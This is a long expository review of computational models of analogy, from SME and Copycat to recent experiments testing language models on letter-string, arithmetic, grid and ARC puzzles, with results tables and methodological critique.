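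For each set, SME looks for statements in the source that connect to the matched ones but are missing from the target, and copies them across with the names changed. The atom's description contains no reason why the electron revolves, so SME adapts one from the solar system: the difference in mass and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. This is a candidate inference, and SME cannot check whether it is true.

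Finally, the program scores each set by adding up the support for its matches. Each match passes 80% of its support down to the matches between its parts, so pairs beneath a lot of shared structure get high scores. In a simpler comparison of flowing water with flowing heat, the match between two GREATER statements has a support of 0.65, the match between pressure and temperature 0.71, and the match between a beaker and a cup of coffee, which play corresponding roles in several statements, 0.93. For the atom, the totals are 6.03 for the version that pairs mass with mass, 4.04 for the one that uses temperature, and 1.87 for the one that reverses the masses. SME, which has no knowledge of physics, thus gives the highest score to the interpretation that physics teachers intend.

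SME slows down badly on long lists of unconnected facts that repeat the same few relations, but it usually processed the published examples in a few seconds, even on 1980s computers.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also tested SME on stories. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter miss her because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. SME compared this with a story about a small country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour after a failed missile attack, and with one about an eagle that gives feathers to a sportsman, who kills it. SME gave the country story a score of 22.4 and the eagle story 16.8. Across five such sets of stories, the program's rankings agreed quite well with people's judgments of which analogies were sound.

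SME cannot read the stories, though, so a person has to translate them into statements first, and the result depends heavily on the words that person chooses. When Falkenhainer and colleagues removed the requirement that relations have the same name, the comparison of water with heat produced 74 local matches instead of 14. It also produced 26 interpretations, four of which tied for first place, and two of those four paired temperature with the diameter of the containers rather than with pressure. So part of SME's success comes from a person having used the same word, GREATER, in both descriptions.

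ACME, which Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard published in 1989, treats such requirements as pressures rather than rules. Each possible pairing is a unit in a network. The unit for "sun with nucleus" excites the unit for "planet with electron" and inhibits the rival unit for "sun with electron". Pairings also gain activation if the two items are similar in meaning or the pairing matters to the purpose of the analogy. The units adjust one another until the network settles, and the most active pairings form the analogy. ACME can therefore match relations with different names, but it too starts from descriptions that people have written.

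### Copycat on abc and xyz

Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat much less to start with, only the letters of a problem, such as **abc**, **abd** and **xyz**. The program builds its own description of the letters in an area called the workspace. It does this with codelets, small procedures that each do one thing, such as checking whether one letter follows its neighbour in the alphabet. Copycat picks the next codelet by a weighted random choice, so two runs on the same problem can differ.

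The program's permanent knowledge is in the slipnet, a network of concepts such as "successor", "leftmost", "first" and "opposite". A concept becomes active when codelets find examples of it, and activity spreads to related concepts. The closer two concepts are, the more easily one can replace the other, which is how the program implements conceptual slippage. A number called the temperature measures how poorly organised the workspace is. The program chooses more randomly at high temperatures, so its choices become more predictable as good structures accumulate and the temperature falls.

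In the **xyz** problem, codelets typically find that each string is a run of successors, link the c to the z because both are rightmost, and arrive at the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". When a codelet fails to find a successor of z, the temperature jumps, existing structures become easier to break up, and the concept of z becomes highly active. Activity spreads from z to "last", and from there to "first", which describes a. If a codelet now links the a in **abc** to the z in **xyz**, "opposite" becomes active too. That makes it easier for "leftmost" to replace "rightmost" and for "predecessor" to replace "successor". After both slippages, the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the program answers **wyz**.

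Most runs do not get that far. In Mitchell's published results, **xyd** was by far the most common answer. Runs that produced **wyz** were less common but ended at a lower average temperature, meaning that the program had found a more coherent set of structures. People also seldom think of **wyz** but tend to prefer it.

Copycat works only on letter strings. It can relate two letters only if they are the same or next to each other in the alphabet, so it has no way to describe the pattern in **ace**. It also learns nothing from one problem to the next. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) raises the possible criticism that the designer has to code the codelets in advance. Copycat's best-known descendant, James Marshall's Metacat, also works on letter strings, and nobody has extended the design to anything like the range of human analogies.

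### The dispute over hand-made descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that programs like SME leave out the hard part of analogy, which is choosing what to represent. Once somebody has reduced the solar system to a few statements about mass, attraction and orbits, those statements already contain most of Rutherford's insight. They complained that such programs use "very small representations that have the relevant information selected". They also made a stronger claim, that nobody can separate perceiving a situation from the rest of thinking about it "even in principle", so the programs can't be defended by saying that another module will supply the descriptions later. In Copycat, the description of one string depends on the string it is being compared with. For example, nothing about **xyz** on its own makes it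 important that z is the last letter of the alphabet.

This is a practical version of Fodor's worry about relevance. SME never has to work out which facts about the sun might bear on the atom, because it receives a short list.

The Karla story supports the critics. In the text, the hunter has a bow and arrows. In the description that SME received, he has a crossbow and is "warlike", though the crossbow belongs to the eagle story and "warlike" to the one about the country. Those details probably had little effect on the result, since SME's rules for analogy ignore isolated attributes. A causal statement had more effect. SME matched the arrows' lack of feathers with the missiles' lack of supercomputers, as the causes of the two failed attacks, but the text of the second story mentions only that the missiles were badly aimed. Readers may well infer that better computers would have aimed them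 better, and this inference is much of what makes the analogy satisfying, but a person made it and typed it into the description.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that SME's descriptions usually also contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program still has to choose the best interpretation from many. They added that some of the descriptions were much larger than Copycat's, and that other programs had generated many of them for other purposes. They agreed that building a description and using it affect each other, but thought a system could alternate between the two. They considered the claim that the two are inseparable too vague to be a technical proposal.

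Their main example was PHINEAS, a program by Falkenhainer that learns physical theories and uses SME as a component. In a run that Falkenhainer and colleagues describe, PHINEAS received measurements of a hot horseshoe cooling in water but had no theory of heat. SME matched the changes in temperature with the changes in pressure in an earlier case, where water flowed from a beaker to a vial. PHINEAS then retrieved its explanation of the water's behaviour and used SME again to apply it to the horseshoe. This produced a new process, a flow whose rate depends on the difference in temperature. The water had flowed through a pipe and the horseshoe had none, so the program first assumed an unknown path for the heat. It then inferred from its stored information about paths that immersion or contact could provide one.

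PHINEAS is a good answer to the charge that SME works only on descriptions tailored to each example. It only partly answers the deeper complaint, because its descriptions came from software based on Forbus's own theory of how people reason about physical processes. So people had already decided to describe pressures, temperatures and amounts.

CogSketch, a later system built around SME, leaves less for a person to do because it turns drawn shapes into statements such as "left of" and "above" before comparing them. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, recount its results on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of figures. It solved 44 of the 48 problems it attempted, equivalent to about 55 out of 60 on the whole test, while the median in the best-performing age group was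 44. The four problems it missed were among the six that people found hardest. On 20 older geometric analogies, which researchers had redrawn in PowerPoint, it always gave the answer that most people preferred. These results show that a separate module can supply usable descriptions, at least for simple figures. Supporters of structure-mapping claimed much more for it in 2017, when Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that properties such as systematicity hold across a surprisingly broad range of mental processes, from visual perception to conceptual change.

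### Language models as the source of descriptions

Neither side in the 1990s had a program that could read an ordinary story and describe it in general terms. Language models can do this, so researchers can now test whether an automatic description followed by a separate matching procedure is enough to find analogies. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents YARN, a system of this kind built with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

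The language model first splits each story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then describes the events at four levels of abstraction:

- a conceptual label for what happens, here "workload"
- an evaluative label for its effect on the main character, here "struggle"
- a place in the plot, here "main event"
- a stage label that covers several events together, here "work overload"

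These labels let the program pair Johnny's workload with the loss of a relationship in another story, because both are struggles and main events.

The matching procedure takes two events from one story, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and two from the other, *b*₁ and *b*₂. In its basic form, the score for pairing them is

score = ½ [cos(*a*₁, *b*₁) + cos(*a*₂, *b*₂)]

where cos measures how similar two phrases are, according to a separate network that turns each phrase into a list of numbers. The program starts from a high-scoring combination, keeps adding the next best one that leaves every event with at most one partner, and chooses the candidate story with the highest total. Khojasteh and colleagues took this greedy method from FAME, a 2023 descendant of SME. It lacks an important part of the original, because the events have no explicit CAUSE relations between them. YARN can prefer similar events, but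 it cannot prefer connected systems in the way that Gentner's theory requires.

They used two sets of problems. StoryAnalogy-MCQ has 360 very short stories, each with four candidate answers. ARN has 1,096 problems with longer stories that illustrate proverbs, each with two candidate answers. An answer in ARN is "near" if it resembles the original story on the surface and "far" if it doesn't. In the hardest problems, the right answer is far and the wrong answer is near. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for Qwen and then for Llama.

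| Method | Short stories (chance 0.25) | ARN, near (chance 0.50) | ARN, far (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model compares events, answers at once | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| Language model compares events, reasons first | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| Matching procedure, no abstraction | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.20 |
| Matching, conceptual labels | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
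| Matching, conceptual and evaluative labels | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Matching, stage labels | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.36 |

Without abstraction, the matching procedure scores far below chance on far analogies, because it picks whichever story has the more similar wording. Conceptual labels roughly double its score, but no version of the procedure in the table reaches chance. Khojasteh and colleagues report that YARN outperforms Llama on far analogies, by 0.46 to 0.42, but both scores are below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

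YARN's advantage over Qwen on short stories is also smaller than it looks in the table, where the language model has to match listed events one by one. When Khojasteh and colleagues instead asked Qwen for the high-level message of each story, it scored 0.44 on the short stories, close to YARN's best of 0.46. With the same question, it scored 0.88 on near analogies in ARN, well above any score from the matching procedure. They regard this as an easier task than true analogy, since a model can guess a story's moral without aligning its events.

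Their ablations, which varied one part of the system at a time, show how much abstraction helps in each case. The conceptual labels originally came with a modifier, as in "tasks workload". Keeping the modifier helped with near analogies, and dropping it usually helped with far ones. Among the conceptual labels, those generalised a second time worked best on the hardest cases, but they still reached only 0.41 with Qwen and 0.42 with Llama.

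Reducing each story to a single phrase finally beat chance in every category of ARN. With Qwen this worked however the program compared the phrases, and with Llama it worked when the language model compared them itself after reasoning. But a single phrase has no parts to align, so the matching procedure only measures how similar two phrases are. The improvement on far analogies therefore came from the language model's abstraction, not from structure-mapping.

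Some of the errors recall the 1992 argument. From "Their second anniversary is tomorrow", the language model produced "relationship-anniversary". This is accurate but doesn't help match the event with a pay rise, which would have required something like "success". Khojasteh and colleagues point out that an abstraction may suit one story but be wrong for a particular comparison. They suggest deriving the abstractions from both stories together, which Copycat does with letters. The similarity measure caused other errors because it can rate "reward for hard work" as close to "rejection after hard work".

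The problem sets have faults too. The grammar of some of the short stories reveals the answer, and a preliminary method that compared diagrams of sentence meaning scored about 0.6 on them. In ARN, two stories can illustrate the same proverb with opposite outcomes, and matching events one to one tends to miss such analogies. Models with eight billion parameters were also far from the best available in 2026, so YARN's failures are weak evidence of how well a stronger model would write the descriptions.

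### Ranking the programs by resemblance to people

A program might find good analogies by a method very different from ours. Donvito and Lieto tried to measure this difference by scoring systems from 0 to 1 on "cognitive plausibility". Half of the score depends on whether a system has the mechanisms that psychological theories propose, a quarter on the range of abilities it covers, and a quarter on how closely it matches human accuracy and errors. CogSketch came first with 0.565, followed by SME with 0.549. MET-CL, a program that Lieto and others wrote to generate metaphors by blending concepts, scored 0.413, and language models averaged 0.324. The ranking did not include Copycat or ACME.

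The ranking depends largely on the choice of mechanisms. Four of the six that Donvito and Lieto list come from structure-mapping theory, including one-to-one matching and systematicity. SME has all four because its makers wrote them in. Language models get credit only for drawing inferences. Donvito and Lieto concede that the evidence on whether these models favour connected systems is unsettled, but score them as lacking systematicity for now. This score reflects how engineers designed the models, but training may have produced mechanisms that nobody designed.

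The performance scores are even weaker evidence. SME and CogSketch share a score from a single test, Raven's matrices, and Donvito and Lieto warn that it may be inflated. The language models are old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The ranking is also inconsistent about Llama on the same test. According to the text, Llama's accuracy fell as the problems became more complex, much as people's does, but the table marks its errors as unlike human ones. Giving Llama the credit would raise its performance score on that test from 0.436 to about 0.935, slightly above SME's 0.923. The overall average for language models would rise by only about 0.01, and the ranking would stay the same.

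Changing the weights affects the ranking a little more. If all three parts count equally, and sensory and motor skills count as one ability out of five rather than as half of the total range, language models overtake MET-CL by 0.496 to 0.440, though SME and CogSketch stay ahead. But the ranking measures how closely a program's mechanisms resemble human ones, and a program can score well while doing very little. Of the four cognitive abilities that Donvito and Lieto consider (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and language), SME partly covers one, while language models get full marks for all four. That difference in breadth matters more than the overall ranking for the claim that no existing program compares concepts over a human range of subjects.

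## Experiments that test language models on analogies

Nobody programmed large language models with a procedure for analogy, so if they can compare concepts, they learned to do so in training. Testing whether they can requires problems whose answers they cannot have memorised. Much of the evidence comes from letter-string problems like Hofstadter's, in a dispute that began with GPT-3 in 2022. Researchers were still reporting new results in late 2026.

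### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 took the tests "zero-shot", meaning it had no special training on analogies and saw no solved examples.

Each letter-string problem used one of six changes: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, repairing a letter that broke the sequence, or sorting the letters. In the easiest problems, the same change applied to another ordinary string, so if **abcd** becomes **abce**, then **ijkl** becomes **ijkm**. Harder problems also required "generalisations", such as applying the change to doubled letters (**iijjkkll**) or to a string in reverse order (**lkji**). GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times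 those of the 57 students. Accuracy fell for both as the number of generalisations rose, and the same types of problem tended to be hard for both.

GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, though the best student made no mistakes. Webb and colleagues invented these problems for the study as a written counterpart of Raven's matrices. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, and the answer is 6.

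GPT-3 did worse with stories. In one problem, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to try them to find out, but cannot reach them. The solver then chooses between two stories about Cindy, who is looking at records in a shop. In the first, she suspects the records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but cannot afford them. In the second, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. Both stories have similar events, but only the first matches the causes in the mule's story. Students clearly outperformed GPT-3 on such problems, and when the stories came from different subjects, its choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a first trial.

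Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. GPT-3 found the standard solution, aiming several weak rays from different directions, only after reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress by several roads. The puzzle and the story both come from well-known experiments, so both were probably in GPT-3's training data, but simple recall would not explain why it needed the story. Another task was to move gumballs between bowls using household objects. GPT-3 could match the parts of a helpful story to the parts of this problem, but its proposed solutions made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this to a poor grasp of physics rather than of analogy.

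They concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, which nobody had directly trained it to do. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the effects on the digit matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are public.

### Scrambling the alphabet

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that people discuss letter-string problems on the web, so GPT-3 might have learned the answers or close variants of them. They had no access to its training data to check this, so they changed the problems instead.

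*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, gave a rationale for testing models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar problems with one convention changed, such as the order of the alphabet. The procedure for solving the problem stays the same, so a solver with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while one that depends on the usual convention should do worse on the altered version. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on several kinds of task, including deduction, programming and drawing. The models mostly scored above chance on the altered versions but lower than on the familiar ones. They therefore seemed to have some general skill but also to rely partly on the usual conventions.

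Hodel and West used this alphabet:

**xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse**

They also made some steps two letters long instead of one. In one problem, **qahv** becomes **qahm**, and the solver must change **kwbf** in the same way. In the problem's alphabet, g and m follow v, so the last letter has moved two places forward. The letters z and t follow f, so the answer is **kwbt**. The ordinary alphabet gives no answer here, because m comes nine places before v in it and no letter comes nine places before f. Copying the m would give **kwbm**, which has the same weakness as the answer **xyd** to Hofstadter's problem.

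GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of change. Its performance held up only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, perhaps because neither requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well with the scrambled alphabet as with the ordinary one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and by making up two alphabets of symbols. Across all versions, 136 people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People were about equally accurate with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters moved and worse still with symbols. GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when asked which letter came before or after another in the new order, so it could read the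 alphabet even though it often failed to use it in analogies.

People and the models also made different kinds of errors. Among people, 39% of errors followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The models' errors more often followed no rule that Lewis and Mitchell could identify, or followed one that contradicted the example.

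Lewis and Mitchell (2024) added the harder problems in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With one generalisation, people's accuracy dropped to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three, the scores were 26% and 20%. People therefore had a large advantage only on the easiest problems. Most people also failed the harder ones, which are closer to what Hofstadter had in mind because a reversed string may force the solver to swap "successor" for "predecessor".

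The digit matrices gave a cleaner result. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, since it gave the right position in all nine cases they tried. Perhaps a model trained to predict the next piece of text does best when the answer comes last. GPT-4's success at finding the rule depended on the blank's position, even though the position didn't change the rule. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either people or models.

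Lewis and Mitchell also noticed an order effect in the original story data. GPT-4 had picked the right story 16 times out of 18 when that story came first and 11 times when it came second. Their own tests confirmed the effect in GPT-4 but not in people.

### Counting letters or comparing strings

Solving the **kwbf** problem requires working out that m is two places after v in a scrambled alphabet. Language models were bad at counting, so GPT-4 might have understood the analogy and miscounted. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) first tested GPT-4's counting by asking it for the interval between two letters of the scrambled alphabet. GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time. This is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 could name the next letter, because naming the letter after v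 is easier than working out how far m is from v.

Webb and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running short programs, without telling it to use the tool or mentioning that positions mattered. It usually wrote code to look up each letter's position, and its accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from people's. GPT-4 without the tool scored 21.7%. The version with the tool scored 22.5% when told not to use it, so the improvement came from the code rather than from some other difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped less, and its accuracy remained well below people's.

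In an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report that the model with code got 70 of 120 problems right (58%) and did about as well with a second, previously unpublished scrambled alphabet. Ten problems required adding a letter two places further on. The model answered nine of these without running code and got them all wrong because it used a step of one. It ran the code on the tenth and got it right.

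Many of the remaining errors followed a valid alternative rule. Suppose **xklyw** becomes **xylkw**, and the solver has to change **hrqaj** in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives **jrqah**. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and it gives **haqrj**. In the 2025 paper, 38% of errors were of this kind, almost exactly the human rate in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

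A critic could object that by turning **qahv** and **qahm** into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, the code removed the strange alphabet that was being tested and left a routine number puzzle. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 chose the restatement itself. That choice does seem to be part of analogical reasoning, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have reasoned about the letters without converting them to numbers. The reply also doesn't apply to the digit matrices, where moving the blank required no counting.

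Human performance on these problems also varies more than either side assumed. Hodel and West's students managed the two-letter steps, but the people tested by Webb and colleagues found them much harder than one-letter steps. One difference is that Hodel and West first showed their students an example in the scrambled alphabet, whereas Webb and colleagues gave an example only in ordinary letters. Small changes in the instructions may be enough to change whether a model is judged to be "at human level".

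### Five models on the same problems in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi reused Hodel and West's alphabet in November 2026 to test five newer models. Each model attempted 1,200 problems, 100 for each combination of problem type and step size.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
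| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% with two-letter steps. Four of the five models scored higher, GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. Long and colleagues do not mention giving any model a code tool, so GPT-5.4 apparently kept track of positions in its written reasoning, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. On one-letter steps, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at the low reasoning-effort setting, ten points less than at the high setting.

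Some of the weaker scores may be too low, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem and did not check for other valid rules. On repairing a broken sequence with two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. GPT-4 with code failed all ten of its attempts at this type of problem in 2024, each time because it followed a valid alternative rule.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the high scores. First, Hodel and West's alphabet and problems had been online since 2023, and Long and colleagues did not try a new alphabet, so the material could have been in a model's training data. Memorised answers would not explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning, but a new alphabet would have been a better check. Second, all 1,200 problems are of the easiest kind, without generalisations, so the scores don't show how GPT-5.4 would do on the problems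 where people scored 26%.

### Altered sums and longer puzzles

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple, applied similar reasoning to school arithmetic. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 new versions of the test, which they gave to 25 models. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the average drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, one of the strongest in the study.

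Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized how widely each model's score varied between versions of the test, by about 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could account for this variation. A solver with an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the names and numbers, would typically score about 16 points higher on its best test than on its worst if it took 50 tests of 100 questions each.

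Mirzadeh and colleagues got a more striking result when they added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut scores by up to 65%, and stronger models' scores fell too. Several models still failed after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

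That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The models handled irrelevant information badly, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any people. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so some pupils would surely subtract the small kiwis too.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models' performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted as a limit on reasoning.

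Critics replied that the models failed only because they ran out of space to write their answers. This is a weak explanation of the results for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, because the full answer has only 255 moves and the first mistake came at around move 40. A better objection is that small error rates add up over a long answer. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves correctly only about 8% of the time, even if it understands the puzzle perfectly. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a small trial in which several models were asked to write a program that prints the solution, instead of listing the moves themselves. They did very well with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have remembered it. Another reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), points out that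 some of the original puzzles had no solution.

The Hanoi study is weaker evidence about abstraction than the kiwi problem. It lengthens a familiar puzzle without changing how it is presented, so it mostly measures how many moves a model can make without an error. Both Apple studies also tested models that their developers have since replaced.

### What a changed surface can show

When a score falls after a problem's surface is changed, the solver must have relied on something the change removed, but the lower score doesn't show what. It could be a memorised answer or an ordinary skill such as counting. To find out, experimenters have to restore one thing at a time, as Webb and colleagues did with the code tool. Testing people on the same problems mainly helps to check that the new version is fair. Hodel and West, who ran such a test, made the same point, noting that adults would probably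 outscore children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

A score that stays high when the alphabet changes is more informative, because knowing the answer for **ijkl** does not help with **kwbf**. GPT-5.4's results are therefore good evidence that training can produce the ability to apply a relation to unfamiliar material, at least for simple letter strings. Testing with an unpublished alphabet would make this evidence stronger.

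Even a perfect score would not show that a model can form new concepts, because the solver only has to apply a relation such as "two places further on" in a new setting, using the concept of a successor it already had. It also would not show how the model reached its answers, which is why other researchers examine models' internal states. These experiments hardly test far analogy either, since a scrambled alphabet is still an alphabet.

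### Far analogies on grids

*ARCANA*, published by Chen and colleagues in October 2026, tests far analogy with 200 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to produce the missing grid. The change is based on something in the real world, such as melting ice, burning candles, pulleys, shadows or rings threaded on a pole, but the solver isn't told which.

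At least six undergraduates attempted each puzzle, and 80 people gave 1,659 answers in total, with one try per puzzle. The four models had twelve tries at each puzzle, some with the grids written as numbers and some with pictures added, and got credit if any try succeeded.

| Solver | Tries | Exact answers only | Small slips forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 1 | 58.35% | 68.96% |
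| GPT 5.2 | 12 | 48.33% | 51.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29.19% | 43.06% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 18.66% | 24.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7.18% | 8.61% |

The average person did better in one try than the best model did in twelve. For 93.5% of the puzzles, at least two people got the exact answer.

Finding the analogy seems to help. Chen and colleagues asked people what each puzzle reminded them of, and those who named a suitable source were much more likely to get the grid right. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro recognised the source every time and solved 67%, whereas GPT 5.2 never recognised it and solved none. But solvers can sometimes do without the analogy. One puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, by which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Anyone who notices that the number of purple squares stays the same can solve it without thinking of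 planets, though only one person in six solved it.

Other puzzles require skills besides analogy, much as the letter strings required counting. In one, the solver has to recognise a cat and recolour its eyes, ears and tail. A model that receives the cat as rows of digits may fail because it cannot recognise the cat in them. The models generally did poorly on the animal puzzles, but some matched or beat people on puzzles where the main difficulty was moving shapes precisely.

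The gap between people and models is also less certain than it looks in the table. A single author graded every answer and decided which mistakes were slips, and forgiving slips raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14 points. Chen and colleagues left each model at its default level of reasoning, although the letter-string results show that this setting can matter a lot. All four models date from late 2025, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 by the time Long and colleagues ran their tests. *ARCANA* is therefore good evidence that models were weak at far analogy at the end of 2025, but poor evidence about the best models a year later.

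Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the scores with ConceptSIR, a procedure that borrows conceptual slippage from Copycat. Gemini 3 Pro first suggests what the puzzle might depict, based on colour, shape, movement and the picture as a whole. It then moves from those ideas to related ones. GPT 5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system runs the programs on the examples. If a program fails, the models revise the code or the idea behind it and try again, for up to five rounds. They also check the final answer, because a program can fit every example and still do something absurd on the test, such as deleting the candles.

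Chen and colleagues ran it once on each of 17 puzzles, chosen mostly because the models had rarely or never solved them directly. It solved 9, in an average of 2.22 rounds. The 9 included a puzzle about refraction that none of the four models had solved in any direct attempt.

This is promising but hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not run a control that gave the same two models the same number of attempts and the same feedback without the slippage step. ConceptSIR combined two models, made many attempts and could check its programs against the examples, all of which might help without any slippage between concepts. The choice of model clearly mattered too. In an early trial with GPT 5, the procedure spent 15 rounds on a puzzle about beads falling into a container and never produced the idea that beads pile up. With GPT 5.2 writing the code, it solved the puzzle within three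 rounds.

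## Scores on the ARC tests, 2019 to 2026

*ARCANA*'s coloured grids resemble those in an older, better-known series of tests, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, and the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Because the series has run for seven years, it shows change over time better than a single experiment can.

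### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet presented the test in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and a program that plays superhuman Go may be unable to learn draughts. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills or, as *PotARCin* (2026) words it, acquiring them "from limited task-specific experience". Without some weights, his formula is

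intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has since learned about the task. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain tasks. No general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can use the formula to rate a real system. ARC is a practical substitute. It is meant to hold priors constant, and it measures how well a solver does with very little experience.

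The priors come from research on what infants understand, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, lists four kinds of prior: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The test's games contain no letters, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so education should give a player little advantage.

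An ARC score works less well as a substitute for a rating by Chollet's formula when the model has already practised on similar problems. Under the formula, that practice counts as experience and should lower the model's rating, but the ARC score doesn't include it.

### Puzzles on grids

As in *ARCANA*, the solver of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle works from a few before-and-after pairs of grids. This is the first pair in one of the public training puzzles, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

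```
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. . G . . .        . . G . . .
. G . G . .   -->  . G Y G . .
. . G . G .        . . G Y G .
. . . G . .        . . . G . .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
```

The intended rule is that yellow fills every area that green encloses. A solver might instead conclude that a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides, but other pairs in the puzzle rule this out. They have larger enclosures, where black squares with black neighbours turn yellow too.

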